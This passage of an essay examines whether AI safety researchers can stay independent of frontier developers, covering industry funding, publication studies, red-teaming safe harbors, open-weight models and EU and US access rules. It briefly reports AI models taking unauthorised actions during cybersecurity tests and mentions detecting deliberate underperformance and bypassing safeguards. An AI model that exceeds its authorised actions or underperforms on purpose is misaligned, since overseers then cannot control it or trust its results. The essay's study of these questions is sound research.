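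The best evidence in the institute's favour is its own publications. In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute disclosed the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then examined how alignment failures in Anthropic's model had contributed. Anthropic helps fund the Alignment Project, and the incident also embarrassed the institute, so a government body that only wanted to keep developers happy would probably have published less.

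The government is therefore not neutral, but it may not need to be. Its interests differ from the developers', and that can be enough to get a finding published that a company would rather keep quiet. The arrangement is weakest when a finding is awkward for both. If the ELLIS team shows that models behave better when they notice they are being tested, the result will cast doubt on the government institute's evaluations as well as the developers'. The team would then be in dispute with the body that was supposed to protect it, and would have to hope that its own institute or another funder took its side.

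For these reasons, a stricter scorer could reasonably lower the rating for the third-party condition to "partly met", but the Alignment Project would still have the highest score of any case.

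## What publication records show about the whole field

The Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Even if all 60 teams are free to publish whatever they find, the choice affects the field, because a funded method gets more students and more papers than an unfunded one. A developer has the same kind of effect when it chooses whom to fund, as Novartis did on a small scale when it chose a Berkeley department. A field can therefore lean towards industry even if every researcher in it is free, and studying one group at a time would not reveal this.

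### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) takes its main example of this effect from heart medicine. Some irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, can cause sudden death, so in the late 1970s some cardiologists hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would save lives. They disagreed about how to test such drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

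Drug companies looked for partners among researchers who used the quick method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. The researchers they funded published a lot, wrote textbooks and advised the regulator. By the mid-1980s, researchers without company money were using the quick method too. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

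Morganroth held the same views about method before and after companies paid him, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without needing to corrupt anyone, through a process they call industrial selection.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly industry funding can change which methods a field uses. Suppose half of a field's researchers use a method that suits industry and half use one that does not. Companies fund only the first half, which doubles how much each of them publishes and how many successors each trains. The ratio of researchers using the favoured method to those using the other is two to one after one round, four to one after two and eight to one after three. The favoured method's share therefore rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, without anyone changing their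 mind or withholding a result. If funding added only 10% to a researcher's output and successors, the method would take about 22 rounds to reach 89%.

Holman and Bruner tested the idea more carefully by simulating 20 researchers who compare two treatments. One works 50% of the time, and the other, sold by a company, works 45% of the time. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the company's treatment look better than it is, and the company pays the researchers who use those methods to run extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. Newcomers are more likely to copy productive researchers. All the researchers weigh the evidence rationally, and money never affects their judgement. Even so, the more the company spent, the less likely they were to settle on the better treatment. The company's money made no difference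 if everyone used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour.

In the simulation, public money could make things worse because company support helped researchers qualify for it. Researchers ran between 50 and 100 trials a round, and a public agency funded those who ran more than 75. About half qualified on their own. With 20 extra trials funded by the company, about 90% of the researchers it supported qualified. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, public funding made the simulated field much more accurate.

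A simulation can show that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. Holman and Bruner also assumed that the company sells the worse treatment. If an AI developer funds researchers because their methods find real flaws in its models, the same process could improve the field.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies can favor certain researchers by giving them data as well as money. A researcher with a company's data can publish larger studies than rivals, and leading journals prefer large studies. That researcher may later judge rivals' work as an editor or reviewer. They also describe "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research into other causes of the harm its product does. Coca-Cola, for instance, funded research on obesity and lack of exercise. They think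 social media companies have done something similar by supporting studies of why users share false stories rather than studies of how the platforms spread them.

Their essay relies mainly on examples, the strongest of which come from tobacco, oil and medicine. Three months later, the same four researchers published a count.

### Ties to industry and who declares them

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for any year in which one of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written a paper with their staff. They counted ties that fell within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to disclose competing interests.

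By this measure, 49% of the papers had at least one author with a tie, but only 20% of all the papers disclosed one, even counting the employers and acknowledgements they listed. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with a tie. About a third of the 80 academic editors also had ties, and no paper disclosed them.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and a tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. But almost all the prominent authors, those with six or more papers in the sample, had ties. Companies may help people become prominent, or they may seek out people who already are. The pattern could also be partly chance, since someone who writes many papers with many people is more likely to write one with a company employee.

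The team also estimates that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. That figure is much less certain, because the team assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals print their names.

A tie does not necessarily mean influence. The most common tie was a joint paper, and a paper written with a Google employee would count even for an article about Facebook. The academics who ran the 2020 election studies with Meta would also count as having ties, though they took none of its money and disagreed with it in public. But public records miss a lot of funding. The team checked editors' CVs and found that only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in the public data.

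The study therefore measures association, not independence. It does measure disclosure directly, and fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld the data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot check the count. They list their own ties, including a Meta grant that named one of them and Microsoft funding for a centre two of them belong to.

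In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that 59% of AI papers on ethical and social questions in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). That is close to the share for social media, but both figures only count ties.

### What companies and universities study

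If companies had skewed the field's research, the choice of topics might show it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The model sorted these into eight topics by title and abstract. The researchers divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

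The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing models and about alignment. Few dealt with what happens once people use the products, and work on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, for eight areas in which they think deployed systems pose high risks. They found such work in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing their counts by each group's total gives the following shares:

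| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The gap between 4% and 6% comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Some of the universities run hospitals, which may explain part of the gap. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. The two groups wrote equally little about persuasion, flattery and addiction, which a company would have good reason to avoid.

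That similarity is harder to explain than the gap. Industrial selection could have made universities resemble companies. Or university researchers may want to study how people use chatbots but lack the data, because the companies keep the records. Another possible explanation is that the two groups agree about which risks matter most. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI is the greatest danger would work on alignment with or without a developer's money. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, which they think spread from the companies to university centres, but their data cannot separate the two causes.

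The study also provides little evidence about funding, because it sorts papers by their authors' employers. A Stanford paper that OpenAI paid for would count as a university paper. Companies may study their deployed products without publishing the results. A keyword search would also miss a paper on emotional dependence that never used the word "addictive". The team works for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, so it had an interest in finding gaps, though it has published its data and code. The study found a fairly weak association between employer and topic, but it did not measure independence.

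The social media study recorded papers' ties to industry, so these ties can be compared across topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used the papers' shared references to sort them into five groups. Industry ties were unusually common among papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare among papers about how platforms work. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on how platforms work, but each got about half as many citations.

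One would expect this if company money drew attention away from the product's design and towards its users. But the authors say they cannot tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or chose researchers who already studied it. The field's research would be skewed in either case, though individual researchers would have given up some of their freedom to choose the question only if companies changed what they studied. That freedom is what the tests of critical independence cover.

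### Whose papers get attention

Industrial selection works faster if other researchers notice and copy the work that companies support. Gnewuch and Ruas measured this for 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using the papers' acknowledgements to identify funders.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
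| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None found | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The typical industry-funded paper got about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. The ratio in the last column shows a much larger advantage, and Gnewuch and Ruas use it to say that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact. But the ratio is misleading because each group has a different threshold for "high impact". An h5-index of 570, for example, means that 570 papers from the five years had at least 570 citations each. The ratio also tends to be higher for smaller groups, and the industry-funded group is about a fifth the size of the publicly funded one. A random half of any set of papers keeps at least half of the set's h5-index, and usually more, so its ratio tends to be higher even though the papers are no better.

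They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

They also conclude that industry-funded research is insular, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups. People who work on similar problems cite each other regardless of funding.

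The large difference in median citations remains. It may reflect influence, but it may also arise because companies can afford to fund researchers who are already successful. Companies also produce widely used tools, such as Meta's software library PyTorch, and researchers who use a tool cite its paper. The social media study likewise found that papers with ties to industry got about twice as much attention as the others, but it could not determine whether exclusive data, publicity or the researchers' own standing was responsible.

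Gnewuch and Ruas show an association between funding and attention, but they do not examine researchers' freedom. Their data stop in 2022, before most of the current AI boom, and cover AI in general, not safety. The data also leave out non-financial help, such as computing or access to a model. The share of papers that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies had begun publishing on their own websites instead of at conferences.

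### Joint teams and academic teams

In the Triple Helix model, universities and companies adapt to each other through joint work. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, doubts that this fits AI. Helix models assume that universities still matter and that the partners depend on one another, but if companies have most of the money, data and new talent, universities may have to do all the adapting.

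Houssard tested this with about 9,250 AI papers that had published code. University and other public researchers wrote 79.5% of them, company researchers wrote 5.1%, and mixed teams wrote the rest. Houssard compared the range of topics using Shannon's entropy, the measure behind Leydesdorff's indicator. Academic papers covered a wider range, and papers with an industry author tended to combine topics in more conventional ways.

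The mixed teams resembled companies more than universities in their choice of topics. After first appearing online, 23% of papers from academic teams went on to formal publication, compared with 14% from mixed teams and 5% from company teams. All three rates are low, perhaps because the databases missed some conference papers. Mixed teams did best at attracting both citations and users for their code.

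This partly supports the balance argument. Differentiation has survived among academic teams that work alone, which have kept their own habits in a field that industry dominates. But in joint work, the two sides did not move equally toward each other. Houssard borrows the term "asymmetrical convergence" for this, meaning that the partners become more alike and industry gains most.

Like the other three studies, this one measures association, so it cannot show that the company authors caused the difference. An academic who already shares a company's interests is more likely to write a paper with its staff, so the difference may again reflect selection rather than a change of mind. Working habits are also not the same as independence, because a mixed team that picks a conventional topic and never sends the paper to a journal may have been free to do otherwise. The sample leaves out papers without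 code, which probably excludes most research on AI policy.

### Delayed and withheld results in other sciences

None of the four studies could count results that researchers held back, because publication records contain only published work. *Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) surveyed academic researchers in Germany about holding back results. Its evidence is more than a decade old and comes from outside the AI industry, but it comes closer than publication records to testing whether researchers can publish unwelcome findings.

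The study compared restrictions on disclosure among researchers with different sponsors. Researchers who don't mind secrecy may be more willing to take a company's money in the first place, so the study adjusted for this kind of self-selection. It still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the view that industry sponsorship puts disclosure at risk. The adjustment makes the study more informative about cause than the counts of ties and citations, although adjusted survey data are less reliable than an experiment.

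The secrecy in the German survey does not prove that sponsors suppress bad news, since a company may ask for a delay so that it can apply for a patent, as Novartis could at Berkeley. A warning about a model rarely contains anything to patent. If most of the secrecy in the survey concerned inventions, the survey may be a poor guide to how often a safety group would stay silent.

In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention several studies of what sponsored researchers conclude, all from outside AI. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Reviewers with money from the soft drinks industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Sponsors could produce this pattern by pressuring scientists or by choosing ones who already doubted the link.

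### The five conditions in a field that leans

The five conditions describe one group's relations with its partner, so every group in a field could meet them while the field as a whole still favored the companies. In the invented example, the companies only decided whom to pay, and none of them owned a laboratory, sat on its committees or delayed a paper.

Holman and Bruner make a similar point about 2014 guidelines for researchers who accept company money. The guidelines recommend varied funding, freedom to publish and independent third-party oversight, which are close to three of the five conditions. Heart researchers had much of this, but the companies could still favour one method. Critics of the quick method attended the conferences, the drug regulator oversaw the process, and many company-funded researchers also had public grants.

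Mixed support can even add to the problem, as it did in the simulation. When the Alignment Project judged whether applicants could deliver their projects, a team that had built its record with a developer's money or computing would have looked more capable than one that had not. Nobody has shown that this affected the results, and the fund's preference for underrated areas should counteract it. Holman and Bruner would go further and have funders ignore company-funded work when judging an applicant's record. This seems hard on researchers who did that work well. It is also impossible unless researchers disclose who paid, and the social media study suggests that many do not.

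Besides protecting individual groups, an active third party would have to find out which questions companies are neglecting and fund research on them, even if the researchers studying them have published less.

Houssard's results give some support to keeping joint work outside the core, since academic teams that worked without companies stayed distinct. But this condition is about how one university organises its work, not how many researchers in a field should avoid joint work. That number matters most among the people who edit journals and train students. In social media research, few of the most prominent authors had avoided joint work.

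The mutual need between a company and a researcher changes most when the company can choose from a whole field of researchers. Robert Winkle took money from drug companies when certain heart drugs were new. After he found signs that the drugs could kill and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They still needed cardiologists to test their drugs, but they could choose others.

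## What is different about frontier AI developers

After drug companies cancelled Robert Winkle's contracts, other cardiologists could still test the drugs because hospitals could buy them. An AI safety researcher who falls out with a developer may lose access to the model they study. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and anyone who wants to test it needs an account that the developer can close.

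### Permission to test a model

Meta controlled the data in the 2020 election studies, but outsiders can see many of the posts on its platforms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a chatbot's answers are not public in this way, so its developer has even more control over who can study them.

Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers' rules in early 2024. Most of the companies' terms of service prohibited things a safety test has to do, such as talking a model past its safeguards or getting it to write abusive material. The terms exist to deter people with bad intentions, and some companies, including OpenAI, often did not enforce them against researchers. But the terms allowed a company to close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even to sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost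 accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was a coauthor of theirs, an artist who had reported that Midjourney's image generator produced plagiarised images. Midjourney suspended the artist's account repeatedly and without warning.

The paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check them. It also describes subtler effects, saying that researchers may choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or share sensitive findings only with people they know. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who do such research, so they exclude anyone the rules had already discouraged from doing it.

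A developer can limit what a group studies through terms that every user has to accept, even if the group has never taken a developer's money and the developer has no say in how it is run. This weakens the separate core condition for anyone who studies a closed model.

An ordinary account also gives access only to the finished product. Some questions require a version without safeguards, the model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes before answering. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, records what nine developers offered outside researchers as of June 2026:

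| Developer | Money or credits for safety research | Access beyond the public product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually $1,000 in credits, occasionally more | A very limited number of partners who test before release |
| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 in credits, plus its gift to the Alignment Project | Outside assessors it trusts |
| Google DeepMind | A fund of $5–15 million a year | Possible for researchers the fund supports |
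| Meta | No programme found | Outside evaluators of one model before release |
| xAI | No programme found | None found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No programme found | Anyone can download their open models |

Deeper access can reveal behaviour that a model's answers might not show. OpenAI says several outside organisations have read its models' reasoning and could identify deliberate underperformance from it. But OpenAI chose those organisations. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that it helps to know someone at the company.

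The most capable models may never reach outside researchers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

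Anthropic's reply is a good argument for outside scrutiny, because some of the worst incidents so far have involved unreleased models. But a company may have less need of a university's approval for a model it only uses internally, because there are no outside customers who want to know that it is safe. Internal use would therefore weaken mutual need. It would also weaken mixed support, because nobody else could supply the model.

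### Protection for researchers who break the rules in good faith

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. One, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised use of a computer, so the developer would declare the research authorised. It would also give up its right to sue these researchers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

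A company can't promise that nobody will be prosecuted, since making certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose. The promise would also give little protection if the company alone decided who was acting in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's rules for security research allowed in 2024.

A researcher protected from lawsuits could still lose their account, so the proposal adds a technical safe harbor. The company would try not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, would reinstate any it suspended by mistake and would run an open appeals process. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might be against its interests.

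To apply this, someone has to distinguish researchers from criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest leaving that to universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which developers already donate credits. A university would give its own researchers access and answer for any misuse. This arrangement would create an active third party where none exists now, whereas a promise from the company alone would mainly strengthen the separate core. They concede that a developer could still undermine the scheme by accepting only a few partners or by excluding critical ones.

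Developers have been slow to adopt these ideas, although many prominent AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, though the exact scope was unclear. The paper reported that Cohere permitted deliberate attacks on its system but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares six authors with the paper, reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

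In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. It exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and rules out lawsuits. It covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, which goes well beyond security. However, it applies only to research that people report to the company. It offers no appeal against a suspended account and does not mention the right to publish.

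It is unclear whether any frontier developer has signed up to HackerOne's framework for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI vets the members of its testing network and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. In May 2026, the HackerOne record for an Anthropic programme (Anthropic, 2026) listed the older protection for security research but not the new one for AI. That programme had already closed, so the record is weak evidence about Anthropic's current policy.

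Anthropic's disclosure terms also require researchers to notify the company before they publish a vulnerability. The company says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The requirement is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use at once, but less so for a finding that the model flatters its users, because publishing that puts nobody at risk.

OpenAI now also pays for some safety findings through its Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious misuse and safety risks that are not security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it excludes reports that merely show a model being rude or repeating information that is easy to find online. A bounty gives researchers a safe way to report a fault, but the company decides which faults count. A professor could not use the program to argue that the product should not be on sale.

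### Computing power and pay

In 2025 xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips. Marlowe, a cluster that researchers across Stanford share, opened with 248. Stanford is one of the richest universities, so the gap is wider for most others.

The credits that developers give away do little to close the gap. In September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to solve a single mathematical problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A researcher who received the full $1,000 from OpenAI's access programme would have had less than a thousandth of that. Google DeepMind's fund is much larger, but it has to cover many projects.

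Universities also struggle to compete with developers on pay. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a rival, and only a few people could get such offers, but no university could have come close to matching them. The pay gap makes shared posts, such as Zico Kolter's, more attractive to both sides.

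Developers still need graduates from universities, and they meet promising ones early through training programmes. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise newcomers in MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research. Developers also benefit from having many outsiders with different skills look for faults, because no company has staff who know every language or every field in which a model could do harm. Outside researchers found that safeguards can fail when people write in languages with little text online, and that customers could remove some safeguards through the companies' own tools for adapting a model.

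Like the drug companies, though, a developer can replace one research group with another, so mutual need between a developer and any single group is weak. The gap in resources weakens it further because the group has more to lose. Outside credibility is a partial exception, since a company can't produce it internally.

### Working through a developer's own tools

Academics increasingly use the companies' models to write code, check arguments and draft papers. A 2026 dispute among mathematicians shows what can go wrong, though it was about credit rather than criticism.

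Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, on the equations that describe how fluids move. Willison writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily for almost a year. The software company Kilo writes, based on Buckmaster's account, that the two paid for these tools themselves, put every draft into Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August.

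On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize. OpenAI had started work only on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the seven had been solved, and it used roughly 10,000 AI agents. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a line of research it learned about from the pair's work, and whether private material from Codex had contributed.

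OpenAI denies this. It says it did not look at either mathematician's data while working on the proof. It also says Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. Altman added that the two approaches appear to be different. But the company conceded that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

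These statements can both be true, because the two months include the breakthrough in August and the concession could refer to data from earlier in the year. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the pair's work. OpenAI did not need to use it, because a rumour that a problem is within reach is valuable to a company that can spend millions of dollars on that problem within a week.

Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, pressed to have Alpöge left off as an author because he worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" This is one side's account but, if accurate, it shows how a developer's standing in a field can put pressure on an academic it neither employs nor funds.

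The danger is more direct for a safety group, because a group that uses Codex to draft a critical paper about OpenAI's models sends OpenAI the text as it writes. Novartis had to negotiate for the right to see the Berkeley department's papers 30 days before publication. OpenAI's rules may well stop anyone from reading the draft. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, and personal account holders can opt out. But the group has to rely on OpenAI's word and would find it hard to prove a breach.

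The tool might also work less well for some purposes than for others. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to limit the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing AI models, without telling users when the limits applied. After researchers objected, it agreed to make the limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Safety researchers often train models for their experiments, so a hidden limit could have spoiled a result without their noticing.

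Dependence on AI tools makes it harder to keep joint work outside a group's core research, because a separate contract or building does not keep a writing assistant out of the group's other work. It does much less harm to mixed support, because a group that studies OpenAI's models can write its paper with Claude, or with a model on its own machines, and lose little by switching, although it cannot replace the models it wants to study.

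### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models privately, alter them and examine their internals. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside testing used Meta's Llama models because nobody could close a researcher's account.

Open-weight models are now close to the best public ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a common scale of benchmark results to find when a closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different scale and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four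 months.

Studying a model is expensive even when a university can download it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 14 chips like those in Stanford's cluster. A good university can manage that, but it cannot train a comparable model.

Open-weight models are well suited to studying how models of this general kind behave. A team can test whether a training method survives later training, as Baines and colleagues did with the charter for trading crews. It can also remove a model's safeguards to see what they were preventing, or examine its internals for signs that it recognises a test. The team's own copy stays the same, so another team can repeat the work years later, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model halfway through a study. DeepSeek has also released versions saved partway through training, which lets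 researchers see when a behaviour first appears.

It is harder to find out where a model's behaviour came from. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) calls a model open-source only if its developer releases the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. A few developers, such as the nonprofit Ai2, publish their data, so researchers can trace a behaviour in those models to its source. Developers that release weights are not always open about other things. In 2025, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave them higher scores on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

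Researchers also can't tell from an open model whether a particular closed product is safe. The product includes filters, monitoring and instructions that outsiders never see, and only the company knows how people use it. They can't tell how an unreleased model behaves either. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so three months is only the gap to the best public model, and the gap to the best private one may be larger. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, researchers with open weights will encounter it after the developer does.

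Even so, open weights strengthen mixed support more than anything else in current AI research. A team with its own copy needs no further help from the developer, which cannot take the files back. The developer may still have some legal control, since Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in certain copyright disputes. The supply of new open-weight models is less secure because it depends on companies continuing to release them and governments allowing it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against one.

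### Rights of access in Europe and the United States

The European Union already gives academics a legal right to some companies' data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under the Digital Services Act for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern serious risks to society, such as harm to elections or public health. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and make their results free to read.

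A national regulator decides who qualifies and sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The regulator is a fully active third party because it can supply evidence and enforce the terms. A team like the one that studied the 2020 election could use this process to request a record of changes to Facebook's ranking, though the team would still have to know that such a record might exist.

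The act covers platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. A chatbot that searches the web might be covered if enough people use it, and researchers might then learn how people use the chatbot. They would not get access to a version without safeguards or to the model's internal workings.

The EU regulates the models themselves through the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show they comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

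The code also includes close equivalents of both protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing their findings. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which would address part of Buckmaster's complaint. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

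These terms are better than those most of the university groups in the earlier cases had, but developers choose which evaluators get them. Developers have to publish their selection criteria, whereas under the Digital Services Act a regulator approves the researchers. A company could choose only specialist testing firms and leave out universities. The AI Act lets the European Commission test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, who could include professors, but they would be working for the Commission on questions it had set.

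| | Digital Services Act | Code of practice for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can study | Internal data from large platforms and search engines | The most capable AI models |
| Who chooses the researchers | A national regulator | The developer, by published criteria |
| Is it binding? | Yes | Only on companies that sign |
| Publication | Researchers must publish their results | Developers can normally delay it by up to 30 business days |

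American researchers have no comparable right. The US government, however, has had early access to some models since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before release. CyberScoop reports that both companies have said government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in their models. Unfavorable findings from this testing can therefore become public, at least once the company is ready to announce them.

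In April 2026, Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the companies still made the final decision about what to release. Two months later, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, within days of the model's public release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

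This makes the US government a powerful third party, but one concerned with national security rather than open criticism. A professor who joined its tests might see a model early but not be free to publish the results. The government can also cut researchers off, since anyone studying Fable 5 through an ordinary account would have lost access when the suspension took effect.
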